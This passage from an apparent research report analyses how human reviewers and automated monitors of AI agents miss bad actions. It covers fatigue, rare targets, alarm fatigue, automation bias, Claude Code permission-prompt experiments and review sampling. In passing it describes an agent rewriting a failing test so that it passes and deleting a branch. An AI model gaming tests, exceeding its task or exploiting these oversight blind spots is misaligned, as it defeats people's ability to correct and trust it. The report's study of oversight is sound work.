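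Utah's earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, has a similar structure. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients in advance and for the next 1,000 afterwards, then 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The review plan lists what to measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks. It also doesn't return the AI to full review after a fault, whereas Dodge's plan restores full inspection after one defect. The state can end the agreement at any time.

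Agreement with a physician is also an imperfect measure of safety. The State of Utah reported in slides on early Doctronic data that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with one another, and that the AI was generally too cautious. Some disagreements are therefore ordinary differences of opinion, and an unnecessary refusal lowers the agreement rate as much as a dangerous renewal does. Doctronic has also graded its disagreements by risk, and none of the cases reported in roughly the first three months ranked above "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

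Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law, counts the staged review among the pilot's meaningful safeguards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. But Utah's medical board wanted the pilot halted, Constantin (2026) reported in July in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*.

The pilot also shows that separate counts build up slowly. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes the 250 advance reviews as applying to each group of medicines, although the draft agreement counts patients overall. Separate counts make sense, because a good record on allergy tablets is weak evidence about blood thinners. But the approved list has at least eight classes of medicine, so 250 reviews in each would total at least 2,000. From January to September, Doctronic received 2,317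 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them.

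## How repeated alarms and approvals change human reviewers

The calculations so far treat a monitor's recall as fixed. But a human reviewer's recall depends on how long they have been reviewing, how many earlier alarms needed no response and how rare bad actions are. An operator who sends a reviewer fewer actions changes these conditions, so recall may change with the sampling rate.

Researchers have named three effects that lead people to miss more of what they should catch. In alarm fatigue, people respond less to alarms after many that needed no action. In the vigilance decrement, people detect less as a long watch goes on. In the low-prevalence effect, people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even with plenty of time to look. A developer who answers permission prompts all afternoon could experience all three at once.

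### Seeing less or demanding more evidence

Signal detection theory separates two reasons why a reviewer might miss more. Suppose each action gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that something is wrong. For acceptable actions, the evidence follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For bad actions, the mean is higher by an amount called d′ ("d prime"). The reviewer objects whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold k, so the recall and false positive rate are:

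r = Φ(d′ − k)  and  f = Φ(−k)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z, d′ measures how well the reviewer can tell bad actions from acceptable ones, and k measures how much evidence the reviewer requires before objecting.

Suppose a reviewer starts the day with the same rates as the billing firm's monitor and by the evening catches only half of the bad actions:

| Reviewer | Recall | False positive rate | d′ |
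|---|---|---|---|
| In the morning | 80% | 5% | 2.5 |
| Evening, sees less | 50% | 5% | 1.6 |
| Evening, demands more evidence | 50% | 0.6% | 2.5 |
| Evening, doesn't look at three actions in eight | 50% | 3.1% | 1.9 |

Recall is the same in all the evening rows, so only the false positive rate can distinguish them, and even that may not be enough. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, points out that lapses of attention are hard to tell apart from a mixture of lower sensitivity and a higher threshold.

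The remedy depends on the cause. A reviewer who can't tell a dangerous command from a safe one needs clearer information, while one who has stopped looking needs a break. A reviewer who demands too much evidence may be making a sensible choice given the odds.

The theory shows how sensible. Objecting is worthwhile when the odds that an action is bad, multiplied by the cost of missing it, exceed the cost of a needless objection. With the normal distributions above, the best threshold is:

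k = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′,  where  β = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss)

For a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who considers misses and false alarms equally serious, the best threshold depends on how common bad actions are. If half of all actions are bad, it is 1, which gives a recall of 84% and a false positive rate of 16%. If 1% are bad, it is 3.3. At that threshold, the reviewer makes the fewest mistakes overall but misses 90% of the bad actions. Keeping the recall at 84% would make sense only if a miss were 99 times as serious as a false alarm.

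Failing to stop an agent from deleting a database may well do that much harm. But each needless objection immediately delays the developer answering the prompt, who rarely suffers the consequences of a miss.

### Losing vigilance during a long watch

In the Second World War, British radar observers on long flights over the Bay of Biscay missed more German submarines the longer they kept watch. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on the monitoring work of tank crews and similar teams.

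*Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) describes an experiment that Mackworth published in 1948. Participants watched a pointer move around a blank circle in equal steps, one per second. Twelve times in every 20 minutes it skipped a step, and they had to report each skip. That is one skip in every 100 movements, the same base rate as at the billing firm.

Accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half hour and then declined more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. Participants in another condition took a half-hour break after the first 30 minutes, and their performance recovered fully. A telephone message after an hour encouraging people to try harder also raised performance sharply. But telling participants in advance to expect more signals at a particular time had no effect, so Shalev concludes that making people more aware of the task's purpose doesn't prevent the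 decline.

Later experiments confirmed the pattern with many other tasks. The decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15.

Researchers still disagree about whether tired watchers see less or demand more evidence. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory found that their participants had raised their threshold, while J. Mackworth and Taylor found a fall in d′, a measure of how well people distinguish signals from noise. A 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions found that d′ fell in the great majority. *The vigilance decrement* reports a recent challenge to such findings, partly because participants in many studies raise too few false alarms for a reliable estimate of d′. An estimate would also be unreliable for a developer who wrongly refuses one safe command in 200.

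Mackworth's pointer is more like an agent's output scrolling past than a permission prompt. A watcher who looks away can miss a skip, whereas a prompt stays on the screen until the user answers it. The research is still directly relevant to how many prompts to show, because it found that people detect a smaller share of targets when events come faster, even if the proportion of events that are targets stays the same.

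### Missing what is rare

People also miss rare targets that stay in view. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. When they cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

Experts under normal working conditions show a similar effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, secretly added 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, to the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cancers in the workload from about 0.3% to about 1%. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where the share was 50%.

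| | In the clinic (about 1% cancers) | In the laboratory (50% cancers) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases wrongly reported | 20% | 27% |

The radiologists missed 15 cancers in the clinic, but at least one of the six readers in the laboratory found each of them. All six readers found the same seven.

Evans and colleagues regard a higher threshold as the main effect of low prevalence, but their figures suggest it may not be the only one here. If d′ had stayed the same, a rise in the miss rate from 12% to 30% should have cut the false positive rate from 27% to about 10%, but it fell only to 20%. The radiologists may therefore also have been worse at telling abnormal cases from healthy ones in the clinic, although 20% is only ten of the 50 healthy cases. They also knew that the laboratory session was an experiment, so prevalence was not the only difference between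 the two settings.

In *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, Schneier quotes an abstract about a simulated baggage search in which researchers varied only the prevalence of targets over 1,000 trials. Observers' thresholds for reporting a target shifted with prevalence, but their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets (d′) did not vary with it. When 98% of bags contained a target, observers raised more false alarms.

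People are most likely to miss very rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that, in a game where players search for 78 kinds of illegal item, they found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise. For an operator, the rarity of each kind of misbehaviour may therefore matter as well as the overall base rate. If 1% of an agent's actions are bad, split equally among ten kinds, a reviewer sees each kind only once in 1,000 actions on average.

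A higher threshold is only part of the explanation. Some searchers get so used to answering "nothing there" that they answer too quickly, and the same could happen to reviewers when a prompt takes one keystroke to approve. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets present in either 10% or 50% of displays, and they attribute most of the misses to wandering attention.

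The effect is also hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the task, including slower responses and searching in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped was adding short bursts in which targets were common and searchers learned whether they had been right. These bursts also raised false alarms.

### Alarms that need no action

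A permission prompt is also a kind of alarm, and hospitals have long dealt with alarms that are mostly false. In one case that became public in 2010, a monitored patient's heart stopped after several low-heart-rate alarms, and none of the staff on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 intensive-care patients over 31 days. The monitors produced about 2.56 million alarms. Of these, 381,560 were audible, which is 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

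Four nurse scientists then judged 12,671 alarms for serious heart-rhythm problems and found that 88.8% were false. The remaining 11% is close to the 14% of flags that were real at the billing firm. Real alarms didn't always need a response either. Of the 168 episodes of ventricular tachycardia (a dangerously fast heart rhythm) that the monitors correctly detected, only 12 lasted the 30 seconds that would call for treatment. These counts exclude one patient whose implanted device ended each episode.

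One patient produced 45% of the alarms the nurses judged. The electrical signal from the patient's heart was weak in most of the sensor readings, so the monitor kept reporting pauses that hadn't happened. An operator whose reviewers face too many false alarms might find that one badly written rule or one unusual user causes many of them.

Drew and colleagues counted alarms but didn't measure how nurses responded. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed how 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York responded to about 1.27 million clinical reminders and 326,000 drug warnings over three and a half years. A typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

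One of the two mechanisms the researchers compared was that people get used to an alert. If so, acceptance should start high when a hospital introduces the alert and then decline. Only one of the six new reminders they could follow showed this pattern. It was a reminder about flu vaccination, and acceptance may have fallen because patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere.

The results better fitted the other explanation, that clinicians can't easily pick out the useful alerts when there are many useless ones. A clinician's acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats about the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference.

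If the first of these relationships were causal, sending more reminders could reduce the number that clinicians act on. With n reminders per visit, the number accepted would be proportional to n × 0.7^n, which peaks at three reminders. The clinicians in the study already received a median of 3.2. But the study compared different clinicians, and those who received more reminders also tended to have sicker patients, so the true effect could be smaller.

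Acceptance rates also can't show whether clinicians rejected the right alerts. A doctor who dismisses a third identical warning about a drug the patient tolerates well has made no mistake. Ancker and colleagues did not know which dismissals were mistakes. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers still have no agreed way to measure alarm fatigue.

Ancker and colleagues didn't find habituation, but that result isn't decisive either, because six reminders are too few to rule it out. In an earlier trial they cite, doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical study fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. An operator could still act on the stronger finding by removing duplicate requests before reducing anything else.

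### Dangerous commands among routine prompts

The 13.6% recall used in the last section comes from an experiment that Anthropic reported in August 2026. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a test environment. The testers knew they were in a coding study but weren't told which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which didn't run even if the tester approved it.

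Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier that runs in Claude Code's auto mode:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier stopped 89% of the commands and the testers stopped 13.6%. If each command had needed approval from both, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, so the testers would have added almost nothing. The testers blocked 14.6% of the commands that the classifier also blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed. The commands the classifier allowed apparently looked harmless to people too.

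Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate stayed the same.

This decline fits the vigilance decrement, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Unless the researchers chose that command's position at random, the testers who got past 50 prompts may have been the ones who approved everything quickly from the start. The published rates also don't show whether testers became worse at telling dangerous commands from safe ones (a lower d′) or needed more evidence before refusing, because that depends on how many safe commands they refused. If they refused 3% of safe commands early on and d′ stayed the same, the fall from 17% to 5% in dangerous commands caught would mean they later refused only about 0.5% of safe ones. If they still refused 3%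 late in the session, d′ would have fallen from 0.9 to 0.2.

Developers in general may not do this badly, since the testers had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in human review looking weak, because it sells Claude Code and published the result to support making auto mode the default. Other features of the experiment may have made the testers look better than ordinary users. They knew they were being evaluated, and the planted command was obvious. The command was also one prompt in a single session, while a real user might go weeks without meeting a dangerous one.

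Evidence from real use is similar but less clear. In sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety pipeline flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. These percentages cover only flagged sessions, and a language model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

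According to the same report, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with 93% in Anthropic's earlier post. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes this contrast as a sign that people examine plans more carefully, which is plausible because a plan arrives once and concerns the whole task. But a user may reject a plan simply to ask for a different approach, whereas most individual commands are routine, so the rejection rates would differ even if users read both with equal care.

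Many users respond to permission prompts by turning them off. By June 2026, 62% had turned off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Some of the standing permission rules that users wrote themselves let the agent run any shell command. Far more let it run any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers almost equivalent. The share of users who had written their own rule for shell commands was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

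These choices lower the sampling rate and inattention lowers recall, and the share of dangerous commands caught is the product of the two. If dangerous commands were equally common in all sessions, and people caught 13.6% of them in the three-quarters of sessions that began with checks on, human review would catch about 10% overall. Standing permissions would reduce that further.

### Reviewers who approve more of the code that agents write

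Developers also review agents' finished work when an agent submits a set of code changes, called a pull request. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents in public projects. Their 11,429 reviews cover about seven months of 2025.

The researchers put each person's reviews in order and divided them into ten equal stages of experience:

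| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Comparing the first and second halves of each person's reviews gives a smaller rise, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and the rest didn't change.

Yu and colleagues ruled out some innocent explanations. The typical pull request didn't get smaller, and reviewers didn't become more lenient in general, because approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. Approval also rose more with a reviewer's experience than with the date.

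They think the most likely explanation is habituation, the decline in attention to a request that keeps recurring. Their main evidence is that comments fell by 22%. They argue that a reviewer whose trust was justified would approve more but inspect the code as closely as before. People whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

This evidence is weaker than it seems, because reviewers who approve a change have less to comment on. The share of reviews that ended without approval fell from 72.1% to 57.6%, a relative drop of 20%. If all comments came from those reviews, they averaged 1.40 comments each at the start and 1.37 at the end. The rise in approvals could therefore account for most of the fall in comments, even if reviewers read the code as closely as before. The number of words fell by 28%, so the rise in approvals leaves a small part of that decline unexplained.

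Justified trust could explain the rise. The agents received updates during the period, and a reviewer who also gives the agent its tasks may learn which ones it does well. The comparison with the review date only partly tests this, because each reviewer's experience also grows over time. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the quality of the agents' code. Without one, they could not check whether experienced reviewers approved more bad changes or simply received fewer.

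Under either explanation, a reviewer can end up catching a smaller share of bad changes. When bad changes become rarer, a reviewer who wants to make few mistakes should require stronger evidence before flagging one. A reviewer with a d′ of 2 who weighs misses and false alarms equally would catch about 62% of bad changes if 20% of changes were bad, but about 46% if 10% were. Even a reviewer whose increased trust was justified would therefore miss a larger share of the remaining bad changes. An operator who counts approvals towards a streak should expect later approvals to be weaker evidence than earlier ones, whichever explanation is right. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and having someone else inspect long runs of approvals by one person.

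Experience may also change how people supervise. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, experienced users more often let the agent act without asking than new users did, but they also interrupted it more often. People who had stopped paying attention would be unlikely to interrupt more, so these users may have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. They may also have interrupted more because they gave the agent longer or harder tasks. An interruption can come too late, as it would for the branch deletion in the invoice task.

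### What happens to attention when people review less

A reviewer who receives fewer requests may read each one more carefully. The testers' results suggest how much this could help. In manual mode, the invoice task produces about 110 prompts, and the branch deletion at action 163 comes well after the fiftieth prompt. At the testers' rate for prompts that late, the developer would have about a 5% chance of stopping the deletion.

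Now suppose Claude Code asked about a random quarter of those actions and ran the rest without asking. The developer would answer about 28 prompts and might block dangerous commands at the early rate of 17%. But the prompts would have a one in four chance of including the deletion, so the chance of stopping it would be about 4%. Random sampling raises the chance of detection only if recall rises by a larger factor than the sampling rate falls. Here recall would rise from 5% to 17%, a factor of 3.4, so sampling less than about 29% of actions would lower the chance of detection.

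A gate avoids this trade-off if it identifies the risky actions. If it picked 28 of the 110 requests for review and the deletion was one of them, the developer would have the full 17% chance of stopping the deletion. Claude Code's auto mode selects whole sessions in a similar way. After its classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, the program goes back to asking the user for approval, so the user gets prompts in sessions where there have already been signs of trouble.

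The timing of reviews matters as well as their number. Mackworth's participants recovered after half an hour's rest, so a person reading sampled records offline could work in sessions of under 30 minutes with breaks between them. But a developer at a blocking prompt can't put off answering without holding up the agent.

The method of selection also determines how rare bad actions are in what the person reads. For the billing firm's 20,000 actions, the figures are:

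| What the person receives | Actions | Bad actions | Share bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 20,000 | 200 | 1% |
| A random tenth | 2,000 | 20 | 1% |
| Actions selected by the firm's gate | 2,160 | 180 | 8.3% |
| Actions that a blocking classifier let through | about 19,740 | 22 | 0.1% |

The last row assumes a classifier that stops 89% of bad actions and 0.4% of acceptable ones. Random sampling doesn't change the prevalence of bad actions among those reviewed, while the gate makes them eight times as common. A person who checks what a good classifier has already passed would see about one bad action in 900, so the low-prevalence effect would be severe even if that person didn't rely on the classifier. They would also be looking for the commands that Anthropic's testers were worst at catching.

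Low prevalence also makes a clean record weaker evidence, because reviewers miss a larger share of bad cases when those cases are rare. If a reviewer with recall r checks 2,000 actions and flags none, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the base rate at 3/(2,000 × r). An operator who measured recall on a test set in which half the cases were bad might find 88%, as in the radiologists' laboratory session, and calculate a limit of 0.17%. The limit would be 0.21% at the 70% recall the radiologists achieved in the clinic, and 0.56%, more than three times the first figure, at the 27% that players achieved with the rarest items.

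Reviewers' recall is therefore likely to be lowest when the agent behaves well, which is also when the operator most wants to rely on a clean record. The operator could measure recall under those conditions by planting known bad cases among the real ones, as Evans and colleagues did. Planted cases may not improve detection by themselves, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found them no better at improving it than having two people read every case.

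## How people come to rely on a monitor that is usually silent

Reviewers who work alone catch a smaller share of misbehaviour when they are tired or when misbehaviour is rare. Adding an automated monitor can lower that share further, because people tend to check less when a machine is also checking. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid's reports, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself.

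Relying too much on an automated aid produces two kinds of error. A person makes a commission error by acting on a wrong alarm or recommendation without verifying it, and an omission error by failing to notice a problem because the aid didn't flag it. On the invoice task, a developer who undid a harmless edit because of a false alarm would make a commission error. A developer who didn't read the rewritten test because they saw no flags would make an omission error.

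Omission errors matter more when the monitor checks only some actions. If the billing firm's monitor checked all 20,000 actions, it would raise 990 false alarms and leave 40 bad actions unflagged. When it checks a random tenth, it raises 99 false alarms and leaves 184 bad actions unflagged. The firm's staff then have a tenth as many opportunities for commission errors and more than four times as many for omission errors.

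### Simulated flights with an imperfect aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared how people did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, gives the details. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and four gauges, and pressed a button whenever one of 100 events needed a response. Half had the computer aid, which announced events and recommended responses. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for six others. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the instruments were always right.

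| Students responded correctly to | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 94% | 82% |
| 6 events that the aid didn't announce | 59% | 97% |
| All 100 events | 89% | 84% |

Any response to an unannounced event counted as correct, because it showed that the student had noticed the event. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions.

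The aid still improved performance overall because it missed few events. It raised correct responses by about 13 percentage points on the events it handled correctly and lowered them by about 38 points on those it missed. If these effects held, an aid would have to announce about three-quarters of events to do more good than harm, even if it never gave a wrong instruction. The billing firm's monitor flags 8% of bad actions, far below that threshold.

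People can make omission errors even when they know that an aid makes mistakes. The students thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, and they still missed many of the events it didn't announce. Students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility for watching the instruments missed more.

Competing work also contributes to complacency, which means watching a machine less closely than its reliability warrants. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on complacency in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. The students had to keep the joystick on target throughout, and a developer who writes other code while an agent works divides their attention in a similar way.

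In a second experiment, Skitka tested possible remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Neither adding a second person nor adding the word "Verify" to the aid's messages reduced either kind of error, and the added word can't help with an event that produces no message. Explaining both kinds of error to the students beforehand reduced the wrong instructions they followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but had no effect on how many unannounced events they missed.

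### Cancers that the software didn't mark

Trained professionals can make omission errors too. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, studied software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. They gave 20 professional readers 60 cases, half of them cancers, and deliberately included many cancers the software had missed. It had put no mark on nine of the 30 cancers and marked only the wrong places on another 11. Nineteen other readers judged the same cases without the software.

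| Share of decisions that were correct | With the software | Without the software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers with no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy cases with no marks | 94% | 88% |

Some of the cancers were probably invisible on the images. After the researchers excluded six of these from the analysis, readers using the software still judged only 33% of unmarked cancers correctly, compared with 54% for readers without it.

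The readers may have searched unmarked cases less thoroughly. They may also have noticed something suspicious but taken the lack of marks as a sign that it was harmless. With the software, they wrongly recalled only 6% of unmarked healthy patients, compared with 12% without it, which suggests that the second explanation accounts for part of the drop. In terms of signal detection theory, they demanded more evidence before recalling a patient. If their ability to tell cancers from healthy cases had stayed the same, that change alone would have lowered detection of unmarked cancers from 46% to about 32%, more than half of the fall.

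It was reasonable for the readers to demand more evidence, because in an earlier trial with the same software, each set of 60 cases had contained only one or two cancers that it left unmarked. Nobody told them that the new set was different, and many didn't notice. Of the ten who answered a questionnaire afterwards, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, although it had missed two-thirds instead of about one-third. Five found its marks more useful than before. An operator who lowers an agent's sampling rate without telling the people who rely on the monitor puts them in the same position. The log looks much the same, or perhaps cleaner, but the absence of a flag is now weaker evidence that the agent behaved well.

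Alberdi and colleagues didn't assign readers to the two groups at random, so the groups may have differed. The readers with the software also did somewhat worse on cancers that it had marked correctly, where a missing mark can't have misled them. Subtracting that difference would reduce the gap on unmarked cancers from 25 percentage points to 16. In the earlier trial, where the software missed fewer cancers, it had no significant effect on readers' average accuracy.

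### Wrong advice from a language model

Newer trials have given doctors advice from language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is a randomised trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six invented patients and could consult ChatGPT. One group received advice without errors. The researchers inserted serious errors into the other group's advice on three of the six cases.

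The group given flawed advice averaged 73.3% and the other group 84.9%, according to the newsletter AI-Rx. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about 23 percentage points. Some of that gap may exist because correct advice helped the other group, since no group worked without ChatGPT.

The physicians' errors were mainly commission errors, since they followed explicit advice. The closest equivalent in monitoring is a language model that reviews an agent's action and wrongly labels it safe. A developer, even one trained in AI, may then accept the label without reading the command.

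### How warnings on some items affect trust in the rest

A flag on one action may also change how people judge the actions without flags. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found that when fact-checkers put warnings on some false news headlines, people believed the other headlines more, including false ones that nobody had checked.

In the first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. Some participants saw six of the false headlines tagged as disputed by fact-checkers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered the average rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187, while the average for false headlines without a tag rose to 0.229. Both effects were small, perhaps because many participants overlooked the tag.

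In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing, and told them that fact-checkers had checked 75% of the headlines. One group saw the headlines without stamps, a second saw a red "FALSE" stamp on three-quarters of the false headlines, and a third saw those stamps as well as a "TRUE" stamp on three-quarters of the true headlines.

| | No stamps | "FALSE" only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" |
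|---|---|---|---|
| Would share false headlines stamped "FALSE" | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| Would share false headlines without a stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| Thought headlines without a stamp had been verified | – | 38.3% | 16.0% |

Some increase in trust is rational. When the only stamp used was "FALSE", 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines were true, compared with half of all the headlines. Pennycook and colleagues show with a Bayesian model that a reader who reasons correctly should believe unmarked headlines more. How much more depends on how much has been checked. At the billing firm, an unflagged action is almost as likely to be bad as any other, so a developer who trusts an action noticeably more because it has no flag is making a mistake.

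In this experiment, a stamp reduced sharing of a false headline by 13.7 percentage points, and the lack of one increased it by 6.4. At those rates, stamping fewer than about 32% of false headlines would increase the sharing of false news overall. The billing firm flags far fewer than 32% of bad actions, but the effect of a missing stamp would probably be weaker if people knew that most items go unchecked.

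Pennycook and colleagues tested only headlines, but they expect the effect to extend to other partly corrected information, such as product claims and rumours within a company. An agent's log has the same structure, since only some of the bad actions are flagged. But half of the headlines were false, so trust in the unflagged ones could rise a lot, whereas a developer already expects nearly every action to be fine. The participants also had to judge every headline, while a developer may never open an unflagged action. Any harm from flags in a log may therefore come mainly from changing what the developer reads. A direct test would give two groups of developers the same log, show the monitor's flags to only one group, and compare how many of the unflagged bad actions each group found.

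### Whether using agents erodes the skill to oversee them

In the cases above, the reviewer could have found the problem by looking properly. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer": people who use agents for long enough may lose the ability to find such problems.

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. As a machine takes over more of a task, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is happening at any moment. But the operator is still supposed to step in when the machine fails, which tends to happen in rare and difficult situations that need the most skill. People who learn a job with an agent from the start may never acquire that skill.

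Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. A developer who assumed the latter would accept the agent's work on the invoice task, because the agent rewrote the failing test so that it passed. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If companies train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries that discourage scrutiny.

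The paper argues a position and reports no new experiment. Some of its evidence comes from other activities, such as a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Such findings make skill loss plausible, but they don't show how much worse a developer becomes at spotting a dangerous command after a year with an agent. The developers' shortcuts could also come from time pressure, in which case their skills might be intact.

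The argument complicates the case for sending people fewer actions, because fewer prompts may make a reviewer less tired in the short term but also give them less practice over time. Mitchell and colleagues recommend saving approvals for decisions that need human judgement, grouping related actions for review, and having people regularly do the underlying work without AI. An operator who checks less could use some of the time saved for that practice.

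### Whether people can learn how much to rely on a monitor

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. Adapting also requires feedback. A user who follows a bad search result often finds out, but a developer may never learn that the monitor missed something. Several of the mammogram readers didn't notice that their software had become much less reliable.

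People do better when someone tells them how reliable the advice is. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT. The advice was seriously wrong in three cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

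The case ratings came from three other language models, so they gave the physicians new information about which advice was wrong. The gain may come as much from this extra checking as from better judgement about when to trust ChatGPT. An operator could easily provide an equivalent of the benchmark figure by displaying the monitor's sampling rate and recall, but the trial doesn't show whether that would help without the case ratings.

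An interface can also show the difference between "not checked" and "checked and passed". The headline experiment supports this, since adding "TRUE" stamps removed the implied truth effect. However, the stamps also made people less willing to share true headlines that had no stamp. The equivalent in an agent's log would be operators becoming more suspicious of harmless unchecked actions, which they might welcome up to a point.

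What the labels mean depends on how the operator chose which actions to check. For the billing firm, the share of bad actions under each label would be:

| Label | Random tenth checked | Actions chosen by the firm's gate |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 14% | 59% |
| Checked and passed | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| Not checked | 1% | 0.1% |

When actions are sampled at random, those the monitor passed are less likely to be bad than those it never received. The gate reverses this, because it sends the monitor mostly risky-looking actions and the monitor misses a fifth of the bad ones. A developer who took "checked and passed" as the safest label would then put more trust in the riskier actions. The label for an unchecked action should therefore also give the reason, such as "not checked: low risk" or "not checked: not sampled". Even then, a "low risk" label will be wrong whenever the gate misjudges a risky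 action.

### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act as requiring that overseers be able to watch for anomalies, remain alert to automation bias, interpret the system's outputs, and override or disregard them. They add that such frameworks contain little about whether people can realistically do this at every decision.

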